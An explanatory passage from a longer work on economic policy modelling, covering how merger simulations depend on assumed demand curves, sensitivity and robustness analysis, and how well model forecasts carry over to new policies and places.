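A model cannot support a conclusion when plausible assumptions lead to opposite decisions and no available evidence shows which assumptions are right. Merger simulation is a clear example, because economists usually know how customers respond to small price changes but have to guess how they would respond to large ones.

Suppose two companies each sell jam at $5 a jar, and a jar costs $3 to make. When one raises its price a little, 10 percent of the customers it loses go to the other. The economist could assume that the demand curve is a straight line, in which case customers become more sensitive to price as it rises. Or the economist could assume a constant elasticity, in which case a 1 percent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales. If m is the profit margin as a share of the price and D is the share of lost customers who switch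 to the merger partner, the two assumptions give these price rises for two identical companies:

straight line: mD / [2(1 − D)]

constant elasticity: mD / (1 − m − D).

For the jam companies, the margin m is 0.4 and the switching rate D is 0.1, so the merger raises prices by 2.2 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second. Oxera's *Innovative approaches to modelling merger price rises* (2018) uses the same margin and switching rate to show how much the predicted price rise depends on the shape of the demand curve.

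The second figure is easy to check. A margin of 40 percent is most profitable when the elasticity is 2.5. After the merger, the company keeps a tenth of the customers it would otherwise have lost, so the elasticity for a joint price rise is 2.25. Its best price is then 2.25/1.25 times its cost, or $5.40. With the straight line, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, so the best price is only $5.11.

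The next table adds the yogurt merger from the section on finding which assumption failed.

| | Jam | Yogurt |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 40% | 50% |
| Lost customers who switch to the partner's brand | 10% | 33% |
| Price rise, straight line | 2.2% | 12.5% |
| Price rise, constant elasticity | 8% | 100% |

Suppose an authority challenges mergers that it expects to raise prices by more than 5 percent. The yogurt forecasts differ by a factor of eight, so they are more sensitive to assumptions than the jam forecasts, but the authority should challenge the yogurt merger either way. The jam forecasts differ by less than a factor of four, but the decision on that merger depends on which forecast is right.

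The problem is not limited to these simplified cases. Crooke, Froeb and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Assumed Demand Form on Simulated Postmerger Equilibria*, compared merger simulations that used four common demand curves: linear, constant elasticity, logit and the "almost ideal demand system" (AIDS). Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, draw on that work and report that constant elasticity and AIDS can easily predict price rises several times as large as those from the other two. They illustrate this with four curves that share a price of 4, a quantity and an elasticity of −2 at that point, so anyone who had only seen prices near 4 could not tell them apart. If a single company took over the whole market, it would charge 5 with the linear curve, 8 with constant elasticity, and a price in between with the other two.

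Werden and colleagues think that ordinary sales records almost never contain enough price variation to determine the shape of the demand curve, and that economic theory doesn't determine it either. If so, the authority reviewing the jam case can't tell whether the merger would raise prices by more than 5 percent.

### Getting around the problem

The authority could also look for evidence of how the companies changed their prices when their costs changed. Werden and colleagues point out that the curves that predict large price rises after a merger also predict that companies pass on more of any change in their costs. Suppose a bad harvest once added 10 cents to the cost of every jar. With the straight line, both companies would have raised their prices by about 5 cents, and with constant elasticity by about 17 cents. Because the merger forecast is sensitive to the choice of curve, price lists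 from that time might decide a case that years of ordinary sales data could not.

Instead of predicting the price rise, an economist can calculate how far a merger would have to cut costs to leave prices unchanged. The answer doesn't depend on the shape of the demand curve, because if prices stay the same, there is no need to know how customers would respond to higher ones. The jam companies would have to save 22 cents a jar, about 7 percent of the cost, which they might be able to show. The yogurt companies would have to cut the cost of a tub from $2 to $1. Both figures hold for a straight-line demand curve and for one with constant elasticity.

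Third, each side could use the assumption that favors its opponent. An authority trying to block a merger would use linear or logit demand, and the merging companies would use constant elasticity or AIDS. Under this rule, the authority would win the yogurt case and neither side would win the jam case.

Werden and colleagues wanted American courts to require something similar. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to admit expert testimony only if its methods are scientifically valid and fit the facts of the case. Werden and colleagues proposed that an expert who simulates a merger should either justify each choice that is likely to matter or report how much the results change without it. Facts about the industry can often justify a choice. In a 1995 case about white bread, the Justice Department's expert found that shops added a fixed percentage to the wholesale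 price, and this determined how the simulation should treat them. The treatment of shops can matter as much as the demand curve. If each shop is a local monopoly and already charges the price that maximizes its own and its suppliers' combined profit, a merger of suppliers may leave shop prices unchanged.

Reporting a range of results doesn't work for every assumption. Werden and colleagues think that no useful sensitivity analysis may be possible for the assumption about how companies compete, so the expert needs solid evidence for it. The companies' accounts can provide some, as in the yogurt example. A simulation that implies a negative production cost can be rejected before it is used to predict the merger's effects.

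In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick*, an appeals court threw out a large damages award. The plaintiffs' model implied that Brunswick would have had half the market without the conduct at issue, but Brunswick had already had three-quarters of it before that conduct began. The court objected to the model because it contradicted this known fact, not because it rested on assumptions.

### Leamer's fragile inferences

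For the planned merger of the telephone companies WorldCom and Sprint, Werden and colleagues plotted the predicted rise in average long-distance prices against two elasticities that economists had found hard to estimate. The predicted rise ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, and readers could find the forecast that matched their own view of the elasticities. The econometrician Edward Leamer had called for this kind of reporting two decades earlier.

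Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the ones they like. The usual standard error doesn't account for this, because it measures only the uncertainty from limited data. Leamer imagines a roomful of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Four times as many volunteers would halve the standard error, but if rulers are too crude, the extra measurements wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

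Leamer held that an inference is fragile, and not believable, if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it, and that researchers should therefore report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions. If the assumptions lead to radically different conclusions, Leamer would either suspend judgment or work harder to narrow down the assumptions.

Leamer's example was the death penalty. A regression of murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 on a full list of variables implied that each additional execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five readers who disagreed about which variables certainly belonged in the regression and which were doubtful. For each reader, Leamer found the highest and lowest estimates the data allowed when the doubtful variables could be dropped. The table shows the results for four of the five readers.

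| Reader | Variables that certainly belong | Effect of one execution on murders |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 23 fewer to 1 fewer |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment, economic conditions | 16 fewer to 10 fewer |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | 26 fewer to 12 more |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | 17 fewer to 4 more |

The rational maximizer can be fairly confident that executions deter murder, but the bleeding heart can't be sure whether they reduce or increase it. A reader who saw only the figure of 13 would not know how much the conclusion depended on the choice of assumptions.

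The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which variables are doubtful. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that this decision is as arbitrary as choosing which regressions to publish, and that the extreme estimates contain no information beyond that in a standard statistical test. The first objection is serious, because extreme values may come from models that hardly anybody believes, and a wide enough search will make almost any result look fragile. But if a researcher publishes the list of doubtful variables, readers can at least dispute it, which they cannot do when the discarded regressions are unpublished.

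Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, agreed with much of Leamer's complaint but not with his remedy, sensitivity analysis. They thought it had helped a little, but that empirical work became more believable mainly because researchers looked for better sources of variation, such as lotteries and accidents of policy.

Angrist and Pischke use Isaac Ehrlich's studies of the death penalty to argue that sensitivity tests can miss a flaw in research design. Ehrlich had found a substantial deterrent effect, and the Supreme Court cited his work in 1976 when it allowed executions to resume. Critics found that one of his results depended on including the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose. Ehrlich replied that those years contained useful variation and should stay in. Angrist and Pischke think the main fault was that he never isolated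 changes in executions that were unrelated to the other causes of murder. He did use instruments, including past spending on the police and the size of the population, but he gave no reason to think they were good ones, and adding or dropping variables would not have fixed that.

They are right about the death penalty, but a little hard on Leamer. He had also written that once the error in the model outweighs the error from limited data, researchers should look for other kinds of evidence, including experiments. He compared this to measuring a coin with a micrometer instead of crude rulers.

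Sensitivity analysis is still needed even with better sources of variation, because an untried policy has no lottery to study. The jam authority can't randomize mergers. It might find a good natural experiment in the cost of fruit, but it would know to look for one only after seeing that the forecast depends on the shape of the demand curve.

### Which fact does the estimate rest on?

Re-estimating a large structural model under every alternative assumption can take a very long time, and readers usually can't do it. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (2017), Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed a measure that researchers can calculate with very little extra computation and publish next to their estimates.

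Economists often estimate a structural model by choosing the parameters that bring it as close as possible to several facts at once. For each fact there is a gap between the data and the model. G is a matrix that records how much each gap changes when each parameter changes, and W is a matrix of the weights that the economist puts on the facts. The measure is

Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W,

where G′ is G with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of Λ gives the change in one parameter estimate when one fact is off by one unit. A reader who suspects an error in a fact can multiply it by that entry to find how far the estimate is off.

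Suppose an analyst estimates the coffee town's b from two facts. A bad harvest raised the price by 10 cents, and sales fell by 20 cups. A similar town far from the port, where coffee costs 50 cents more, buys 100 fewer cups. The gaps are 20 − 0.1b and 100 − 0.5b, so both are zero when b is 200. G has the entries −0.1 and −0.5. With equal weights, G′WG is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and Λ has the entries 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 and 0.5/0.26 = 1.92.

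Suppose a reader suspects that people in the distant town like coffee less and would buy 10 fewer cups at any price. The estimate of b is then too high by 1.92 × 10, or about 19, so the true value is about 181. The predicted effect of the tax falls from 60 cups to about 56. The same error of 10 cups in the harvest figure would have changed b by only 4. The reader can work this out without the analyst's data or code, and learns that the distant town deserves most of the scrutiny.

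The calculation is exact here because the gaps are linear in b. In most structural models it is an approximation that works for small errors. It also can't detect faults that don't affect the fitted facts. The two jam forecasts used the same margin and the same switching rate, so errors in those facts can't explain why the forecasts differ.

### Models that agree and are wrong

A result can be wrong even if it holds up under different assumptions, just as a sensitive result can be right. For example, Angrist and Pischke describe many studies in which children in smaller classes did worse in tests, even after researchers controlled for the children's backgrounds. This was probably in part because schools often put struggling children in smaller classes.

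The trade models of the early 1990s are a similar case. They made different assumptions about competition and used different calibrations, yet Kehoe and colleagues note that they performed much alike, and the section on trade agreements showed that they performed badly. The model of Spain's tax reform did much better, and its results also changed little under the common alternative specifications. Economists who checked only whether their results survived a change of assumptions would therefore have had no way to tell that the Spanish model would predict better than the North American ones.

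Economists put a lot of effort into deriving the same result from different assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins defended this practice in 1966 by saying that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If several models are false in different ways and still give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't come from any one of their false assumptions. *Epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) describes this idea, known as robustness analysis, as popular among some scientists and philosophers.

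Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three models each have a 70 percent chance of giving the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all three give "yes", the probability that the answer is yes rises to 93 percent. If they can go wrong only through an assumption they all share, they are right or wrong together, and the probability is 70 percent.

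Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, explain which assumptions economists should vary. Some assumptions describe the mechanism being modeled, such as a merged company's interest in customers who switch between its brands, and modelers hope these are true. Others exclude separate influences, as when a simulation assumes that the merger won't affect costs. A third group, which the paper calls tractability assumptions, serves only to make the mathematics workable. An example is the assumption that demand for jam is exactly a straight line, which nobody believes. Dependence on these assumptions is the kind to worry about, because the result may be a product of the mathematics.

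The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness is not evidence. A model's result follows from its assumptions, and deriving it again from other assumptions adds no new observation of the world. If economists knew that one of the models was true, they could trust any prediction that all the models shared. But if every model is false, their agreement may reflect only something they have in common. Sugden similarly objected that robustness analysis only compares models with one another.

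Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis isn't empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. They argue that its value is in showing that a conclusion doesn't depend on a particular false assumption. Suppose there is good evidence that customers switch between two brands and that companies charge the most profitable price. An economist who uses a straight-line demand curve to predict a price rise from these facts has evidence for the facts but not for the straight line. If other curves also lead to a price rise, the economist has no new evidence, but the existing evidence now supports the conclusion without the straight-line assumption.

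This answers Orzack and Sober, but only when there is independent evidence for what the models share. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova criticized robustness analysis on this point in 2011, arguing that models are rarely independent in the way it requires. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), but the problem is real in applied work, where economists tend to change the assumptions that are easy to change.

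A merger simulation's prediction can look robust only because every version shares the same assumption. All four demand curves predict that a merger of competitors will raise prices, but none of these simulations allows for cost savings, and without them, as the earlier section explained, a simulation can never predict a fall. Trying a fifth demand curve would not show an authority whether prices might fall. The authority has to change the assumption about costs, using evidence from the companies' factories on how large a saving is realistic.

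## Whether success in one policy change carries over to another

Economists can check a policy forecast only after the government has acted on it, so the check helps with the next decision only if a model that was right about one policy is more likely to be right about another. Lucas thought it was. His 1980 essay, *Methods and Problems in Business Cycle Theory*, describes models as artificial economies in which economists can try out policies that would be too expensive to try on real ones. He proposed testing these models with shocks whose effects economists already know fairly well. The more simple questions a model answers as real economies do, he wrote, "the more we trust its answers to harder questions."

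Kydland and Prescott's thermometer example shows both the appeal of this argument and its limit. If a mercury thermometer reads 0°C in ice water and 100°C in boiling water, most people will trust it at 40°C. But mercury freezes at about −39°C, so the thermometer stops working below that temperature, and no number of tests in ice water would reveal this.

Passing a test on one policy change should raise trust in a model's prediction about another only if models that are wrong about the second are more likely to fail the test. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right about a new policy, and models that are right about it pass a certain test 90 percent of the time. If models that are wrong about the policy pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is right only to 53 percent. If they pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises it to 90 percent. Ten independent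 passes of the test that wrong models usually pass would raise the chance to 76 percent, which is less than one pass of the test they usually fail.

The early-retirement bonus was an easy test in this sense. All three forward-looking models passed it, but their predictions of the effect of ending Social Security payments before 65 differed by a factor of three.

### When a result should carry over

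A successful test on one policy is good evidence about another if three conditions hold.

A model's success in predicting one policy change carries over to another only if both policies work through the same mechanism. The analyst who thought that many sellers competed in the second coffee town predicted the effect of a tax exactly but got the effect of a price cap badly wrong. The cap's effect depended on the gap between price and cost, which had not mattered for the tax.

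The new policy also has to leave the model's parameters unchanged. Lucas's investment tax credit breaks this condition, because firms respond differently to a credit they expect to end. The condition seems to have held in Boston, since preferences estimated under the old school zones predicted choices under the new plan about as well as preferences estimated afterward.

Finally, the new policy has to lie within the range already tested, in the size of the change, the kind of people affected and the length of time. Anyone can check this from the records, but the other two conditions require knowledge of how the policy works, which is why Hausman argued for examining a model's assumptions as well as its predictions.

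### Causal roles and support factors

*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the businessman Jeremy Hardie, emphasizes something that these conditions leave out. A good experiment shows that a policy worked in one place. To conclude that it will work in another, people need reasons to think that it can play the same causal role there, as part of a chain of causes that leads to the outcome. A cause also needs other things in order to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen, and people need to know that these "support factors" are present in the new place.

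A simplified version of their formula gives the effect on person i as

effect = a × bᵢ × x,

where x is the size of the policy, a is a fixed number and bᵢ measures the support factors that the person has. An experiment measures a times the average of b times x. If the average of b is half as large in another town, the policy will have half the effect there, even though a has not changed.

Cartwright and Hardie discuss a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed young children and provided extra food. A similar project in Bangladesh had disappointing results. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers did not play the same causal role.

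An experiment in about 80 Tennessee schools found that smaller classes raised test scores. When California began to cut class sizes across the whole state in 1996, it ran short of support factors, mainly qualified teachers. It needed so many teachers at once that schools hired large numbers without full qualifications, and some schools took rooms from other activities. Tennessee's experiment had been too small to cause such shortages.

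### A subsidy ten times larger

Suppose homeowners in a town order 300 insulation jobs a year at $2,000 each, and every $2 off the price adds one job a year. A model assumes that installers will do any number of jobs at $2,000. The town introduces a $200 subsidy, the model predicts 400 jobs, and homeowners order 400. Encouraged, the town considers a $2,000 subsidy, which would make insulation free.

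The town's installers can do only 600 jobs a year. When homeowners want more than that, the price rises until they want exactly 600.

| Subsidy | Jobs predicted | Actual jobs | Price installers charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (tested) | 400 | 400 | $2,000 |
| $600 | 600 | 600 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | 1,300 | 600 | $3,400 |

With the large subsidy, homeowners still pay $1,400, and installers get $1,400 of the $2,000. The model implies that each extra job costs the town $2,600, but the actual cost is $4,000.

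Homeowners respond to price exactly as the model predicts at every size of subsidy, but the availability of spare installers, a support factor, changes. The small subsidy never used up the spare installers. The test therefore could not reveal the limit on installers, because a model that included it would also have predicted 400 jobs. Phoning each installer to ask about spare capacity would have revealed it.

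Cartwright's questions also raise doubts that the table leaves out. Homeowners who pay nothing have less reason to check the work than those who pay $1,800, and may not notice if the installer does only half of it. There may also be fewer than 1,300 uninsulated homes. However, new crews might move to the town within a few years, so the model's forecast could be more accurate for the fifth year than for the first.

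The weakness of Cartwright's approach is that a list of support factors has no natural end and isn't enough to predict how large the effect will be. The town still needs a model to get from 600 jobs to a price of $3,400. For a larger version of a tested policy, though, it is sensible to start the list with whatever the policy will use up, such as workers, buildings or eligible people.

The other approach is to widen the range that the test covers. Higbee (2026), in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, proposes using the results of an experiment's first wave to design a second that concentrates on what matters most for choosing the policy. The paper applies this to PROGRESA, the Mexican school grants, where the aim is to find the grant schedule that gets the most students to graduate. Higbee estimates that the redesigned experiment would cut the expected loss from choosing the wrong schedule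 by up to 70 percent, or about 1.5 percentage points in the graduation rate. These figures come from a model of the program, because the second wave is hypothetical.

### Economic models against machine learning

Many economists expect models built from people's aims to carry over better than flexible formulas fitted to data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests this with laboratory data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. Each person had said what sure payment would be as good as a given lottery, such as a one in two chance of $10.

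They compared two economic models, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, with two machine-learning methods. In expected utility theory, people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. One of the machine-learning methods, a random forest, sorts lotteries into small groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicts the average answer in each group, and averages the predictions from many such sortings.

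When Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to some observations from a group of people and tested them on others from the same group, machine learning predicted best in 38 of the 44 groups, but by a small margin. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another group's answers. They divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods often carried over well, but the random forest's failures were much worse.

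This seems to be because different studies used different lotteries. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people had answered almost exactly the same 27 questions. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these groups alone, the economic models and the machine-learning methods had nearly the same errors.

Their simplified example shows why. Suppose the only data are that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A simple decision tree learns to predict $3 for every lottery. Fitting expected utility theory to the same data gives an estimate of how much people dislike risk. For a new lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although nobody can win less than $10. If a different group values the original lottery at $4, both methods still predict $3, so they are equally wrong.

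A new policy often resembles a new lottery more than a new group of people, so the advantage economic models had in the study by Andrews and colleagues is encouraging. But they had it only on average, and the gap narrowed when the methods were fitted to three groups at once. The study also covered small, well-understood choices in laboratories. None of the 44 groups faced a change of policy, and no prices had to adjust.

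### From Mexico to Morocco

*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) offers a test closer to policy decisions. It compares methods for choosing which Moroccan children should get school grants, given only the results of Mexico's grant experiment and data on Moroccan children without grants. It then checks each method's recommendations against Morocco's own experiment.

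A grant counted as worthwhile only if it cost no more than about $1,000 per extra year of schooling it produced. A grant for a child of six or seven cost $90 a year, so it had to raise the chance of enrollment by roughly 9 percentage points.

| Method | Who should get grants | How it did in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Average effects in Mexico by age and sex | 13% of children | Among the two best |
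| Random forest fitted to the Mexican results | More children | Significantly worse than the simple averages |
| Structural model without a formula for tastes | Not reported as a share | Slightly better than paying for every child |
| Forward-looking structural model | Almost nobody | Among the two best |

The random forest found many differences between children in Mexico that did not help in Morocco, a problem Gechter and colleagues call "contextual overfitting". The structural model that assumed no formula for tastes, a version of Todd and Wolpin's simpler method, overestimated the effects of the grants, probably because it fitted the Moroccan data too flexibly.

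A support factor explains much of the result, since nearly all young Moroccan children were already in school and grants could hardly raise their enrollment. Using the averages from Mexico led to the right decision for these children because the effects there had also been too small to justify the cost.

The forward-looking model's success is less impressive than it looks, because the Moroccan grants were close to not being worthwhile for any child, so a method that recommended giving them to nobody could not lose much. The study is also preliminary and covers only one pair of countries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites a 2019 version of the study as showing that structural models give better recommendations in new places than black-box methods. But in the results above, one structural model did well and one did badly, and simple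 averages did as well as the better one.

### A new policy rule in a simulated economy

Real cases in which a government changed one rule and left everything else alone are hard to find. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, simulated such cases with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the family of macroeconomic models that grew out of Kydland and Prescott's work. The benchmark has eight artificial economies. In each one, learning programs see data generated under one policy rule and predict the next quarter, then face the same task under another rule.

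All the "true" outcomes in the benchmark come from simulated economies. The benchmark can show how a learned formula fails when a rule changes, but not whether a DSGE model would predict the effects of a real reform.

When the policy did not change, the programs' typical error was between 0.004 and 0.08 standard deviations of the variables they predicted. The table gives the errors of one program, a transformer (the kind of neural network used in chatbots), after four policy changes.

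| Change in the simulated economy | Trained under the old rule | Trained on simulations of many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |

The change in monetary policy did little damage to predictions because it kept the economy within the range of its earlier states, while the other three changes moved it outside that range. This fits the condition about range, since a formula that ignores how people behave can still predict well after a policy change that doesn't take it beyond its data.

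The apparent remedy in the last column depends on training simulations that covered a range of rules, including the ones in the test. The test policies were therefore no longer untried, and forecasting became the table look-up that Marschak described. A real government can get such data only by relying on a model to simulate them. Xu acknowledges that if the real economy differs from the model, the extra data can be "confidently wrong". The benchmark includes a stricter test that withholds some rules from training, but the paper reports no results from it.

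Other researchers have combined economic theory with machine learning and checked the results against real data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trained a neural network first on a structural model's simulations and then on actual option prices. The network predicted those prices better than either the structural model or machine learning alone. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) forecast output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 to within 0.8 percent in *Economic World Model*. But they checked their predicted effect of extra government borrowing only against another economic model, which shows that the two models agree in some respects but not that either is right.

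### Policies that nobody can check

Economists can test forecasts only for policies that have been adopted and studied. Both kinds of selection can mislead them about how well a model will predict the effects of the next policy.

Suppose a model predicts that three reforms will create 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 jobs, and each would actually create 2,000. The model is right on average. But the government picks the reform with the highest forecast and gets 2,000 jobs, so the only forecast anyone can check was 50 percent too high. Selection works differently with mergers, because authorities block the ones they think most harmful and economists can check simulations only on the rest.

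The places that try a policy first may also be unusual. Hunt Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomized experiments in which the company Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Predictions based on the first 10 experiments substantially overstated the savings in the next 101, even though each of the first 10 was sound and the mechanism was the same everywhere. Allcott found that utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and that their customers responded more to it.

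Andrews and colleagues' method assumes that the next reform is selected in the same way as the earlier ones. If that holds and a model has already forecast nine reforms, the chance that its error on the tenth will be the largest of the ten is one in ten. If governments are instead four times as likely, relative to other reforms, to use the model next on the kind it handles worst, the chance rises to 4 in 13, or about 31 percent, and this difference could not be detected from the nine earlier forecasts.

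Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases in which they expect a model to fail. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg tested a simple model of how people play a game for the first time, which had predicted play in existing experiments very well. They trained an algorithm to recognize games in which the model would predict play poorly, generated new games of that kind and recruited people to play them. The model did predict their choices poorly, so its earlier success had depended partly on which games researchers had happened to study.

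Governments can't impose reforms on people just to find a model's weak points, but they can reduce the selection in which reforms get tried. When several reforms look about equally good, a lottery could decide which region tries which one. Economists could then check forecasts for reforms that the government would otherwise have rejected, including some that the model had ranked last.
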